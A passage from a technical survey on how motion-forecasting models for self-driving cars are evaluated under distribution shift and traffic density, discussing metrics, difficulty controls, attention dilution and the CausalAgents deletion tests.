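The quality score is also distorted, because a model can collide more often than the naive one and still score three times as high. Wayformer's score of 3.103 on BackgroundAgents is the average of three distance terms between 4.0 and 4.9, a miss-rate term of 1.5 and a collision-rate term of 0.66. Halving the collision rate on both parts would raise the score by 0.13, as would cutting minADE by 12%.

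Quality also changes when the reference model's errors change. MTR's errors on Environments were close to its errors under the uniform split, with a stability of 1.009, but its quality fell from 2.306 to 1.843 because the naive model's errors were lower. The naive model's minFDE was about 8 m on both parts of Environments, compared with more than 10.5 m under the uniform split. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference is an open problem. A constant-velocity model would be easier to interpret than a trained one, but they argue that it is too weak for a useful comparison.

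The AutoBot results need particular caution. Error normally grows with time, so under the uniform split the other four models' minADE is 35% to 38% of their minFDE. AutoBot's is 98% (2.480 m against 2.519 m), and on EgoSafeShift its minADE is larger than its minFDE. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) also trained AutoBot on Waymo, using *UniTraj*, a framework that puts several datasets into one format. They got a minADE of 0.73 m and a minFDE of 1.65 m, a ratio of 44%.

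A second oddity is that AutoBot's Brier-FDE exceeds its minFDE by 0.694 or 0.695 on every part of every benchmark. A model that gave each of six paths the same probability would have a penalty of $(1 - 1/6)^2 = 0.694$. Either AutoBot never learned to rank its paths or the evaluation code did not use its probabilities. Its minFDE and miss rate show no such anomaly, so they are safer to compare.

### Controlling for difficulty

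A gap can appear between seen and unseen sets just because the unseen set contains more hard cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of seen cases are easy, with an error of 1.0 m, and 20% are hard, with an error of 3.0 m. The mean error is 1.4 m. In the unseen set, half the cases are hard, and the error is 1.1 m on easy cases and 3.3 m on hard ones. The mean error is now 2.2 m, a gap of 57%, although the error rose by only 10% on each kind of case.

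Comparing errors within difficulty bands avoids this problem. To get a single adjusted error, the experimenter weights the unseen error in each band, $e_{U,k}$, by that band's share of the seen set, $w_k^S$:

$$e_U^{\text{adj}} = \sum_k w_k^S \, e_{U,k} = 0.8 \times 1.1 + 0.2 \times 3.3 = 1.54 \text{ m}$$

The adjusted gap is 10%.

The bands are usually based on Kalman difficulty, which Feng and colleagues define as the Kalman filter's error at the final time step. Their easiest category, with errors below 10, contains about 24% of trajectories in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2, so raw errors on the three datasets are not comparable.

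Kalman difficulty is an imperfect guide to how hard a case is for a neural network. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on nuScenes, its Brier-FDE was 2.73 for difficulties below 30, 4.52 between 30 and 50, and 4.25 between 50 and 100, so its error was highest in the middle band. This is plausible because the filter ignores the road. It fails to predict the path of a fast car on a sharp bend, while a model with a map may predict the same path easily. Two sets with the same Kalman difficulty can therefore differ in how predictable their traffic is.

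*LongComp* uses the idea to compare two kinds of shift. Stoler and colleagues describe each target agent by its own situation and by its relation to nearby agents. In the closed-world test set, both descriptions occur in training but never together. In the open-world set, at least one is absent from training. Both test sets exceed their validation sets in Kalman difficulty by about the same margin, but MTR's average gap was 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world. Stoler and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of novelty, and the matched difficulty supports them. However, matching the averages doesn't guarantee that the cases within each difficulty class are equally hard, and the two gaps come from models trained on different data.

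Another correction is to divide the model's rise in error by that of a naive reference model. On BackgroundAgents, Wayformer's minFDE rose by a factor of 1.213 and the naive model's by 1.123, an excess of 8% for Wayformer ($1.213 / 1.123 = 1.08$). On Environments, the factors were 1.080 and 0.955, an excess of 13%. Wayformer's raw error therefore rose far less on Environments than on BackgroundAgents, but its corrected rise was slightly larger.

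The corrected figures depend on the strong assumption that a change in the scenes would alter both models' errors by the same proportion. The unseen part of Environments is largely straight roads, which help a model without a map more than one that could already follow a bend, so the correction may be too large there. The naive model also trained only on seen scenes, so some of its 12% rise in error on BackgroundAgents may come from its own failure to generalise.

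### Joint errors in crowded scenes

The choice between marginal and joint measures matters more in denser scenes. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on five pedestrian scenes, testing on each scene after training on the other four and allowing 20 predicted futures. These are the results for AgentFormer. The collision rate is the share of pedestrians whose predicted path crosses another predicted path, averaged over the 20 futures.

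| Scene | Mean number of pedestrians | minADE (m) | JADE (m) | JADE / minADE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.4 | 0.451 | 0.482 | 1.07 | 0.016 |
| Hotel | 2.7 | 0.142 | 0.237 | 1.67 | 0.022 |
| Zara1 | 3.3 | 0.177 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.021 |
| Zara2 | 5.9 | 0.140 | 0.296 | 2.11 | 0.054 |
| Univ | 25.7 | 0.254 | 0.622 | 2.45 | 0.204 |

AgentFormer was more accurate in the most crowded scene than in the emptiest one when measured by minADE, but less accurate when measured by JADE. An experimenter who reported only marginal errors such as minADE could conclude that crowding does not reduce accuracy, even though the model rarely produced a single future that was accurate for every agent.

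Part of the growth in JADE comes from scoring more agents, and would occur even if the model predicted each agent as well as before. If each pedestrian has two plausible choices, two pedestrians have 4 combinations and five have 32, which is more than 20 predicted futures can cover. A fair comparison between sparse and dense scenes therefore scores the same number of target agents in each and varies only the surrounding traffic.

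Crowding also affects the collision rate of real people. In the recordings, 2.1% of pedestrians in Univ met Weng and colleagues' collision criterion, compared with at most 0.2% in the other four scenes. AgentFormer's rate in Univ was 20.4%, so collisions in the recordings account for only a small part of it.

### Intervals and repeated runs

A measured gap is uncertain for two separate reasons, the choice of test scenes and the randomness of training. A confidence interval over scenes addresses the choice of test scenes. Each *ControlledShifts* test set holds about 6,750 scenarios. For a rate $q$ measured on $n$ independent scenarios, an approximate 95% interval is

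$$q \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Wayformer's unseen miss rate on BackgroundAgents is 0.535, with an interval of ±0.012, so its rise from 0.414 is far too large to be sampling error. Collisions are rarer, so their rates are less certain. AutoBot's rate of 0.016 on the uniform test set represents about 108 scenarios and has an interval of ±0.003, or nearly 20% of the value. This is why the collision rate changes by several per cent even when the experimenter has introduced no shift.

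Distances have no such simple formula, but a bootstrap gives an interval for any measure. The experimenter draws scenarios from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the error. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several windows come from one recording, the experimenter should draw whole recordings. With three windows per recording, treating the windows as independent could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. When comparing two models, the experimenter should preferably resample the difference between their errors on each scenario, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

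None of these intervals includes the randomness of training, which only repeated runs can measure. Suppose five runs of one model give gaps of 14%, 22%, 19%, 25% and 15%. The mean is 19% and the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 13% to 25%. If another model has a gap of 16% in a single run, that result can't show whether it is better, worse or the same.

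*ControlledShifts* reports only one run per model and benchmark, but its results hint at how much runs vary. The seen and unseen parts of Environments together form the pool of scenarios that the uniform split samples. Weighting the naive model's minFDE values on these two parts by 85% and 15% gives about 8.0 m for the whole pool, compared with 10.6 m for the naive model trained on the uniform split. Scene difficulty cannot explain this 25% difference because the scenarios are the same. If anything, training on a less varied part of the pool should have made the model worse. Random variation between runs is a likely cause, though an unreported change in settings is also possible. For EgoSafeShift, the same calculation gives errors lower than under the uniform split by 7% for Wayformer and 10% for SceneTransformer.

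Variation of this size affects the scores unequally. The gap against a model's own seen error compares two results from the same trained weights, so a lucky run tends to lower both, and its effect partly cancels. Stability compares two separately trained models, so luck in either run affects the score directly. The 21% rise in Wayformer's minFDE on BackgroundAgents therefore describes that trained model fairly reliably. The difference between stability scores of 0.915 and 0.917 means nothing, and even MTR's lead on the four accuracy measures, 0.93 against 0.86, might disappear in a second run.

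Choosing which version of a model to test introduces a smaller bias. Stoler and colleagues kept the *LongComp* checkpoint (a state of the network saved during training) with the lowest validation Brier-FDE. Chance will make that checkpoint do slightly better on the validation scenes, which lowers the seen error and widens the gap. Setting aside a second group of seen scenes, used neither for training nor for choosing the checkpoint, removes this bias.

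## Measuring the effect of more agents

The most direct way to measure how crowding affects a predictor is to plot its error against the number of agents in each test scene. Two studies did this, one on Argoverse 1 and one on nuScenes, and found opposite trends. The disagreement arises at least partly because the studies differed in what they counted and scored, so neither trend can be taken as the effect of density in general.

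### Two opposite curves

Yang and colleagues tested HiVT-64, the smaller of their two HiVT models, on Argoverse 1. Its minADE rose at every step from the emptiest scenes to the most crowded. The error also rose with density when they retrained the model, whether on a random half of the data or on a half chosen to contain more crowded scenes.

They also measured joint errors on a high-density subset of the validation scenes. After training on the random half, JADE was 0.862 m on all validation scenes and 1.968 m on the dense ones, and the collision rate tripled from 0.049 to 0.148. Part of this growth comes from scoring more agents at once, as in the pedestrian scenes described earlier. JFDE grew much less, from 1.761 m to 2.774 m. An error that grows steadily over time averages about half its final value, and JADE is about half of JFDE on the full validation set. On the dense subset it is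 71% of JFDE, so the errors there were already large early in the forecast. Unpredictable noise in the tracks of partly hidden agents could produce this pattern.

A shortage of dense training scenes explains some of the rise. When the model was trained on the half of the data chosen for density, where 30% of scenes had at least 40 agents instead of 15%, its JADE on the dense subset fell to 1.677 m. That is still about twice the 0.819 m that the same model scored on all scenes.

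Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they tested AgentFormer on 9,041 nuScenes cases, giving it 2 seconds of history and having it predict 20 paths over the next 3 seconds.

| Agents in the scene | Average count | ADE with map (m) | ADE without map (m) | FDE with map (m) | FDE without map (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.07 | 2.24 | 4.67 | 5.16 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 2.02 | 2.16 | 4.30 | 4.72 |
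| 4 to 8 | 5.2 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 4.15 |
| 9 or more | 11.4 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 3.71 | 4.17 |

When the model had a map, its average error was 12% lower in the most crowded scenes than in the emptiest, and its final error was 21% lower. Without a map, both errors stopped falling once a scene had four to eight agents. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra agents can mislead the model and that the map helps it filter them.

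Small differences in this table mean little. For predictions made without a map, Liu and colleagues report an overall ADE of 1.975 m, the same as in the best row, but an overall FDE of 4.21 m, clearly above the best row. No single weighting of the four rows gives both overall figures, so the rows and the overall figures must be based on different weights or different cases. The study also gives no uncertainty intervals or number of cases per row.

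### Why the curves disagree

The two studies cover almost separate ranges. The most crowded nuScenes group averages 11 agents, while Yang and colleagues focus mainly on scenes with more than 40 or 60. Both studies could be right if error falls between one agent and ten and rises between 20 and 100. A few neighbours may help a predictor, for example by revealing that the queue ahead is moving, but the hundredth agent is less likely to add useful information.

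The same agent count can describe different traffic, because a long recording collects more passing agents than a short one. *INT2* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison of datasets that provides the figures needed to correct for this. Dividing the total number of tracks by the number of recordings gives the average count per recording. Multiplying this by the mean track duration and dividing by the recording duration gives the average number of agents present at any moment.

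| Dataset | Agents per recording | Recording length | Mean track length | Agents present at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 36 | 5 s | 2.5 s | 18 |
| Argoverse 2 | 56 | 11 s | 5.2 s | 26 |
| Waymo | 73 | 20 s | 7.0 s | 26 |
| INT2 | 175 | 60 s | 25.6 s | 74 |

Waymo appears 30% denser than Argoverse 2 when every agent in a recording is counted, but the two are equally dense at a given moment. Yan and colleagues report that a third of INT2 recordings contain more than 300 agents. If each agent were tracked for the average length of time, a recording with 300 agents would have only about 128 present at once.

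Agent counts also depend on which types of agent are included. In the samples that Navarro and colleagues compared for *ScenarioCharacterization*, a typical nuPlan scene has about as many agents as a typical Waymo scene (54 against 53), but a third fewer vehicles. It also has fewer agents that form an interacting pair with the self-driving car (24 against 32).

The choice of target agents alone can reverse a curve of error against density. Suppose a model predicts the only moving car in a scene with an error of 2.0 m. In a second scene, the same car drives past nine parked cars. The model's error on the moving car rises to 2.4 m, and its error on each parked car is 0.1 m. The average error over all ten cars is 0.33 m, so the crowded scene looks far easier, although the prediction that matters, for the moving car, got worse. Liu and colleagues call their errors by density "weighted" but do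 not explain the weights or say how many of the scored agents were stationary. Stationary agents could therefore account for some or all of the fall in error on nuScenes.

Slower traffic is another plausible cause, because it keeps errors in metres small. Liu and colleagues did not control for speed or the difficulty of the motion, and their results only partly fit this explanation. The ADE fell by about the same amount with and without a map (0.22 m and 0.27 m) between the one-agent group and the group with four to eight agents, as it would if the targets were moving more slowly. In the most crowded group, the error without a map stopped falling. Either the traffic there was no slower, or something else made it harder to predict.

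### Separating density from speed

An experimenter can test these explanations on a single trained model, without new data. The experimenter should choose targets by the same rule in every scene, such as one moving vehicle per scene, so that parked cars don't lower the average error. They should then count the agents within a fixed radius of the target at the last observed moment and, if the model caps its input, record how many of those agents it received. Finally, they should group the targets by speed at that moment and compare scenes with few and many agents within each group.

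The table shows invented results for 1,000 sparse and 1,000 dense cases.

| Speed of target | Sparse: cases | Sparse: minADE (m) | Dense: cases | Dense: minADE (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 m/s | 200 | 0.40 | 800 | 0.50 | +25% |
| 5 m/s or more | 800 | 1.20 | 200 | 1.50 | +25% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.04 | 1,000 | 0.70 | −33% |

At any given speed, the model is 25% less accurate in dense traffic. The overall error still falls by a third, because four in five targets are slow in the dense scenes and only one in five in the sparse scenes. Giving the dense results the speed mix of the sparse scenes removes this effect:

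$$0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 1.50 = 1.30 \text{ m}$$

This is 25% above the sparse error of 1.04 m. With real data, the change will differ between speed groups, so the table will be more informative than the adjusted mean. Some cells will be nearly empty because few cars drive fast in heavy traffic, so each cell needs a case count and an interval.

An experimenter can control for Kalman difficulty instead of speed, but this measures a narrower effect. Speed at the last observed moment depends only on the history, while Kalman difficulty also depends on the recorded future. If crowding makes drivers brake abruptly, the Kalman filter's error rises, and the experimenter then compares those cases with equally abrupt ones in sparse traffic. This removes one of the main ways density makes prediction harder. The comparison can show whether a network handles additional agents badly when the motion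 itself is no harder to predict, but it would understate the full effect of density.

Controlling for speed has a milder version of the same problem, because congestion often causes cars to slow down. The raw error, which includes slow cars, is what affects a planner used at rush hour, so the raw curve is worth reporting alongside the one within speed groups.

### The BackgroundAgents results

The BackgroundAgents benchmark holds out the Waymo scenes with the most background agents. It always scores predictions of the self-driving car's trajectory, so differences in the mix of targets cannot affect the results. Navarro and colleagues report how the results change from seen to unseen scenes.

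| Model | minFDE, seen and unseen (m) | minFDE | minADE | Brier-FDE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 / 12.76 | +12% | +6% | +11% | +12% | −12% |
| AutoBot | 2.63 / 3.34 | +27% | +30% | +22% | +34% | +12% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 / 5.45 | +23% | +35% | +23% | +31% | −34% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 / 2.94 | +21% | +23% | +20% | +29% | −37% |
| MTR | 3.24 / 3.93 | +21% | +24% | +21% | +26% | −39% |

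The minFDE of the four transformers rose by 21 to 27%, compared with changes of about 1% under the uniform split. The naive model's minFDE rose by 12%, which suggests that the self-driving car's own motion is harder to extrapolate in these scenes or less like the motion in training. This rise is also evidence against the idea that crowded scenes are always easy to predict because traffic is slow. However, many of the background agents may be parked, so scenes with many agents are not necessarily congested.

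Dividing each transformer's rise by the naive model's, as described earlier for Wayformer, leaves an excess of 8% for Wayformer and MTR, 10% for SceneTransformer and 13% for AutoBot. The excess is larger on minADE, at 15% for Wayformer, 17% for MTR and 27% for SceneTransformer. But the naive model's minADE is questionable. On the seen scenes it was 32% higher than under the uniform split, while its minFDE was only 8% higher, which suggests an unusual training run.

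Navarro and colleagues conclude that every learned model degrades more than the naive one, which is true in percentages but not in metres. The naive model's minFDE rose by 1.39 m, and the transformers' by 0.52 to 1.03 m. If harder motion multiplies every model's error by the same factor, other agents or the road must explain the remaining 8 to 13%. If it adds a similar distance to every error, the car's own motion could explain the whole rise. Comparing the models within speed groups would help decide between these assumptions.

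A larger uncertainty is what the models received as input. Background agents in the test scenes are described as masked, but the appendix describes the scenes as densely populated. Masking is more likely, because the collision rates of SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR fell by more than a third. Predicted paths would normally hit more agents if the scene contained hundreds more of them. But the fall shows only that the collision count excluded background agents. The models could still have received them as input, so the conflict remains unresolved.

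The two readings lead to nearly opposite conclusions. If the agents were masked, the rise in error partly reflects their removal, since *CausalAgents*, the work by Roelofs and colleagues that supplied the labels, showed that predictors are sensitive to removing agents. If the agents remained, the benchmark would test extrapolation to higher density. Running the trained models on the withheld scenes with and without masking would settle the question and measure the two effects separately. Without that comparison, the rise of 21 to 27% is not evidence that denser traffic makes predictors less accurate.

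### Training on few agents and testing on many

Some researchers have instead trained a model on a small number of agents and tested it on more. An early example is *Multi-Head Attention based Probabilistic Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2020), in which Kim, Kim and colleagues used drone recordings of German motorways to train an attention model on scenes with at most 10 surrounding vehicles. They then showed its predictions for four scenes, with 3, 7, 11 and 21 vehicles. With 11 vehicles, the predictions stayed close to the true paths and the model's estimated uncertainty was small. With 21, the predicted paths were still roughly right, but the uncertainty was noticeably larger.

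Kim and colleagues attribute the larger uncertainty to the model's lack of experience with such traffic. That would be useful, because a planner could then tell when to be careful. But their evidence is four plots, and they do not report error by vehicle count. A network trained this way learns how widely actual trajectories scatter around its predictions in the training data, and nothing ensures that its uncertainty estimate grows in unfamiliar scenes. The plots show that attention can process twice the usual number of vehicles without obvious failure, but they do not show how much accuracy it loses.

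In *Neural Interaction Energy for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, Shen, Quan and colleagues (2024) compared their model, MATE, with earlier predictors that also model interactions between agents. They used simulated agents that walk around a circular area and avoid each other by a fixed rule. They trained the predictors on scenes with 5 agents and tested them, without retraining, on scenes with 10. In a separate test, they doubled the agents' preferred speed instead of their number.

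| Model | ADE, 5 agents | ADE, 10 agents | Increase | ADE, double speed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-LSTM | 0.306 | 1.486 | 386% | 0.361 | 18% |
| NRI | 0.217 | 0.527 | 143% | 0.269 | 24% |
| RFM (skip 1) | 0.160 | 0.441 | 176% | 0.209 | 31% |
| EvolveGraph | 0.160 | 0.354 | 121% | 0.219 | 37% |
| RFM | 0.156 | 0.333 | 113% | 0.205 | 31% |
| fNRI | 0.151 | 0.310 | 105% | 0.206 | 36% |
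| IMMA | 0.139 | 0.195 | 40% | 0.192 | 38% |
| MATE | 0.111 | 0.173 | 56% | 0.159 | 43% |

Doubling the number of agents more than doubled the error of six of the eight models, whereas doubling the agents' speed never raised error by more than 43%, even though faster agents cover more ground. A ninth predictor, a plain network without an interaction model, has no result for 10 agents. MATE had the lowest error in every test, but IMMA's error grew by a smaller percentage, so the ranking again depends on whether one compares the errors themselves or their percentage increases.

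These increases still combine the effect of extrapolating to more agents with the effect of harder scenes. The circle stayed the same size, so the 10 agents were also packed more closely and probably had to swerve more often. A model trained on scenes with 10 agents would provide a control for this difficulty, but Shen and colleagues do not report one.

Their second simulation comes closer to separating the number of agents from the space between them. Five charged particles attract and repel each other in a square box with sides of length 5. One test doubles the number of particles, while another keeps five and halves the area by shrinking the sides to 3.5. Both tests have almost the same density, about 0.4 particles per unit of area. MATE's error rose from 0.48 to 1.01 with more particles and to 1.34 with less space. IMMA also did worse in the smaller box. But RFM's error rose from 0.79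 to 1.90 with more particles and only to 1.38 with less space.

RFM therefore seems to depend more on the number of agents, while MATE and IMMA are more sensitive to crowding. Particles in a small box exert stronger forces on each other, so their motion may be inherently harder to predict. The same design would suit traffic simulation, where an experimenter could double the number of cars either on the same road or on a road twice as long.

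Such control is rarely possible in real traffic, but the INT2 recordings allow density to be compared with the road layout held constant. Yan and colleagues mounted cameras and lidars on poles at 16 intersections in one large city and recorded traffic over almost a year. They treat rush hour and quieter hours at each intersection as two domains, so a model can be trained on one and tested on the other. They ran such tests with M2I, a predictor that identifies which of two interacting agents influences the other and then forecasts how the influenced agent will react.

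As with re-split data, the most informative comparison is between two models tested on the same rush-hour scenes, one trained on rush-hour traffic and the other on quiet traffic. If the training sets are the same size, the difference between their errors measures how much accuracy a developer would lose by recording only in quiet hours. Rush-hour traffic may also differ in speed and in how readily drivers yield, so part of that loss could come from changes in behaviour rather than the number of agents. To estimate that part, the experimenter could compare the two models on rush-hour moments that are no more crowded than quiet traffic.

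## Finding out why extra agents change a prediction

Prediction error can rise with agent count for several reasons, and the rise alone doesn't show which one applies. Extra agents could draw attention away from the relevant agent, or the model could have learned to depend on agents that don't influence the target. A cap on the number of agents could exclude a relevant one from the input, or heavy traffic could produce interactions that are rare in the training data. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For instance, raising the cap won't help a model that responds wrongly to parked cars, and could make its predictions worse.

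### Diluted attention

Suppose that one relevant agent has an attention score $s$ higher than each of $n$ irrelevant agents, which all have the same score. The softmax formula gives the relevant agent the weight

$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

| Irrelevant agents | Weight if $s = 3$ | Weight if $s = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

With $s = 3$, the relevant agent's weight falls from two thirds to less than a tenth as the crowd grows from 10 to 200, although its behaviour is unchanged. To keep the weight constant, $s$ must rise by $\ln 20$, or about 3.

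Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores among $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. If $\delta$ stays bounded, all weights shrink towards zero as tokens are added. Their theorem for whole transformers assumes a finite set of possible tokens, but the proof uses this only to keep the scores bounded. Keeping positions and speeds within fixed limits should also bound the scores.

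How soon this matters depends on the spread $\delta$. When the team gave the language model Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of computer code, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across its attention heads. At that value, one relevant agent among 200 irrelevant ones could still receive a weight of 0.60. A trajectory predictor may have a very different spread, so an experimenter has to measure it.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Averaged over ten runs, its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 97.1% on 32, 89.7% on 128 and 53.8% on 1,024. Accuracy therefore fell only slightly when the set size doubled, but steeply at much larger sizes. Some of the loss probably has another cause, because the team drew the values from the same distribution at every size, so the largest value in a bigger set is usually closer to the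 next largest.

Real predictors differ from the formula in ways that mostly weaken the effect. They have several attention heads, and one may focus on the vehicle ahead while others cover the general flow of traffic. Their scores are learned, so distant agents may score far lower than nearby ones. If the relevant agent's score leads by 8 instead of 3, it keeps 94% of the weight among 200 others. Some models attend only to agents within a fixed distance, which limits $n$ directly. Most also carry the target's own history around the attention step, so diluting the signal from other agents doesn't erase the information about the target. However, pieces of road often take a share of the same attention, and a busy junction may have many of them.

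### What theory says about larger scenes

Other results suggest that transformers cope well with larger inputs. In *From Small to Large*, Alokhina and Li (2025) treat the input as $n$ points drawn independently from a fixed underlying shape, such as the surface of a scanned object, and prove that the output approaches a limit as $n$ grows. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the position encoding, the bound on the gap between the output and this limit shrinks as $n^{-1/(D+2)}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the shape. For a surface, $D = 2$, so 16 times as many points halve the bound. *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings* (2026) gives a related bound for two graphs of different sizes sampled from the same shape.

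These results don't contradict the dilution theorem, because they concern a different kind of growth. Scanning a surface more finely adds detail about the same object, and its overall features converge, whereas fifty more cars at a junction are new road users, and the target's next move may still depend on just one of them. The convergence results are more reassuring for quantities such as the average speed of traffic than for a driver's reaction to one braking van.

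Graph networks, which pass messages between connected agents, have a different weakness. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) analyses networks that add up the messages from an agent's neighbours instead of averaging them. If the graph connects all cars within 30 m, a car with 25 neighbours receives five times as many messages as a car with 5, and the sum may be larger than any the later layers received in training.

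Yehudai and colleagues define a node's local pattern as its own features and those of its neighbours within a fixed number of steps. They prove that if every large test graph contains a local pattern absent from training, some network fits the training graphs perfectly but makes arbitrarily large errors on the test graphs. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, but in their experiments on artificial graphs, training tended to reach solutions that failed on larger graphs when the local patterns differed.

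For traffic, this suggests that local crowding matters more than the total number of agents, since adding cars and road together leaves each car's neighbourhood largely unchanged. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) leaves open which properties of a graph determine whether a network transfers to larger graphs.

### The CausalAgents deletion tests

Dilution would occur even if a model had learned the right scores. A model may also have learned to respond to agents that don't matter, and *CausalAgents* tested for this in 2022. Roelofs and colleagues call an agent causal if any of the five annotators mentioned earlier marked it as relevant. They told the annotators to include doubtful cases, but on average only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. The average distance from the self-driving car was 28 m for causal agents and 49 m for all agents.

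The team then ran trained models on four edited versions of each scene:

- without any non-causal agents
- without a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the causal ones
- without stationary agents, defined as those that moved less than 0.1 m
- without any causal agents, as a check that the models respond to agents that matter

The main measure is the average absolute change in each scene's minADE. For $n$ scenes with original inputs $x_i$ and edited inputs $x_i'$, it is

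$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{minADE}(x_i') - \text{minADE}(x_i)\right|$$

These are the results after deleting all non-causal agents. The absolute value keeps improvements in some scenes from cancelling losses in others. MultiPath++ is a predictor built on recurrent networks. The first three models learned to predict only the self-driving car, while the last three learned to predict every agent. All six are scored on the self-driving car.

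| Model | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) / minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |

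The often-quoted range of 25 to 38% is the size of the change in error, whether the error rose or fell. The mean error rose by only 2 to 8%. For MultiPath++, the mean error rose by 0.019 m and the mean absolute change was 0.141 m, which implies that scenes where the error rose added 0.080 m to the mean and scenes where it fell subtracted 0.061 m. The prediction improved in 43% of scenes. Most scenes barely changed, but in a few the error changed by more than a metre.

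The six models distinguished between causal and non-causal agents, though imperfectly. Deleting non-causal agents produced an average absolute change of 0.131 m, close to the 0.145 m from deleting causal ones, but the non-causal test removed far more agents. When the team deleted equal numbers, the change for non-causal agents was 0.051 m, about a third of the change for causal ones.

Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predicted paths before and after deleting agents, without reference to the true path. On this measure, Wayformer's predictions changed least when non-causal agents were deleted, but also when causal ones were. Low sensitivity is therefore not always good, because a model that ignored all other traffic would score perfectly when non-causal agents were deleted.

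### More data and randomly dropped agents

MultiPath++ became less sensitive to the deletion of non-causal agents when it was trained on more data. With 10% of the training set, its minADE was 1.222 m, and deleting these agents changed it by 37%. With half the data, the figures were 0.947 m and 28%, and with all of it, 0.900 m and 25%. Increasing the data from 10% to 20% improved accuracy, but deleting the agents still changed minADE by 37%.

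Roelofs and colleagues also dropped agents at random during training while keeping the true path as the target. In the first experiment, they dropped "context agents", which the benchmark doesn't require models to predict, with a probability of 10%. In the second, they added about 30,000 labelled validation scenes to the training data, dropped only agents labelled non-causal, and tested on the remaining validation scenes.

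| Training of MultiPath++ | minADE (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no dropping | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Experiment 1: any context agent | 0.948 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Experiment 1: stationary context agents | 0.819 | 0.183 | 22.3% |
| Experiment 2: no dropping | 0.395 | 0.150 | 38.0% |
| Experiment 2: labelled non-causal agents | 0.373 | 0.138 | 37.0% |

Dropping any context agent made the model slightly less sensitive but also 5% less accurate. This is unsurprising because it sometimes deletes the car that the driver is braking for, which trains the model to ignore such cars. Dropping only stationary agents improved accuracy by 9% and needed no labels. In the second experiment, the absolute change fell by 8%, about as much as the error, so the relative change hardly moved. The published figures don't include the spread across repeated training runs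 for these comparisons, so the smaller differences could be chance.

### Objections to the deletion tests

The labels are subjective, and they omit indirect influence by design. For example, if the self-driving car was following a queue of five cars, labellers were told to mark only the car directly in front. But when the first car in the queue starts braking, its brake lights are an early sign that the others will brake too. A good predictor should use that information, but the test would count its reaction as a fault.

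*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) adds an objection to deleting agents in groups. When two people block the way, removing either one may have no effect because the other still blocks it, but removing both may matter. The team simulated pedestrians who avoid each other by fixed rules, so they could rerun a scene without particular people and see the true effect. The pedestrian of interest often took a different path when more than two "non-causal" neighbours were removed. The recorded path may therefore be the wrong answer for a scene in which all such agents are missing.

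Deletion also creates unnaturally empty scenes, since removing every non-causal agent takes away 87% of the traffic on average. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail on these scenes just because few like them were in its training data. Predictions change less when fewer agents are deleted, which fits this explanation but also fits a model that depends slightly on each of many irrelevant agents. Training with 10% of agents dropped doesn't show which explanation is right, because those scenes are still far fuller than the ones left after deletion.

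Relying on non-causal agents can help a model on ordinary scenes. Parked cars, for example, show where the edge of the road is. Roelofs and colleagues found cases in which the predicted paths no longer followed the road layout after such agents were removed, apparently because the model had relied on them instead of its map. This shortcut fails when parked cars are absent or in unusual places.

Rahimi and colleagues avoid most of these problems by deleting one simulated pedestrian at a time. Deleting an irrelevant pedestrian moved the predicted path by only 0.024 to 0.049 on average in the six models they tested. When they deleted an influential one, the models' estimates of the effect were off by 0.33 to 0.72, and were usually too low. They conclude that recent models already resist irrelevant agents fairly well and that missed influence is the greater problem. But the models' average displacement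 errors were only 0.24 to 0.33, so a single irrelevant pedestrian moved the prediction by 8 to 18% of the typical error, and many such shifts could add up in a dense scene.

### Newer models, one agent at a time

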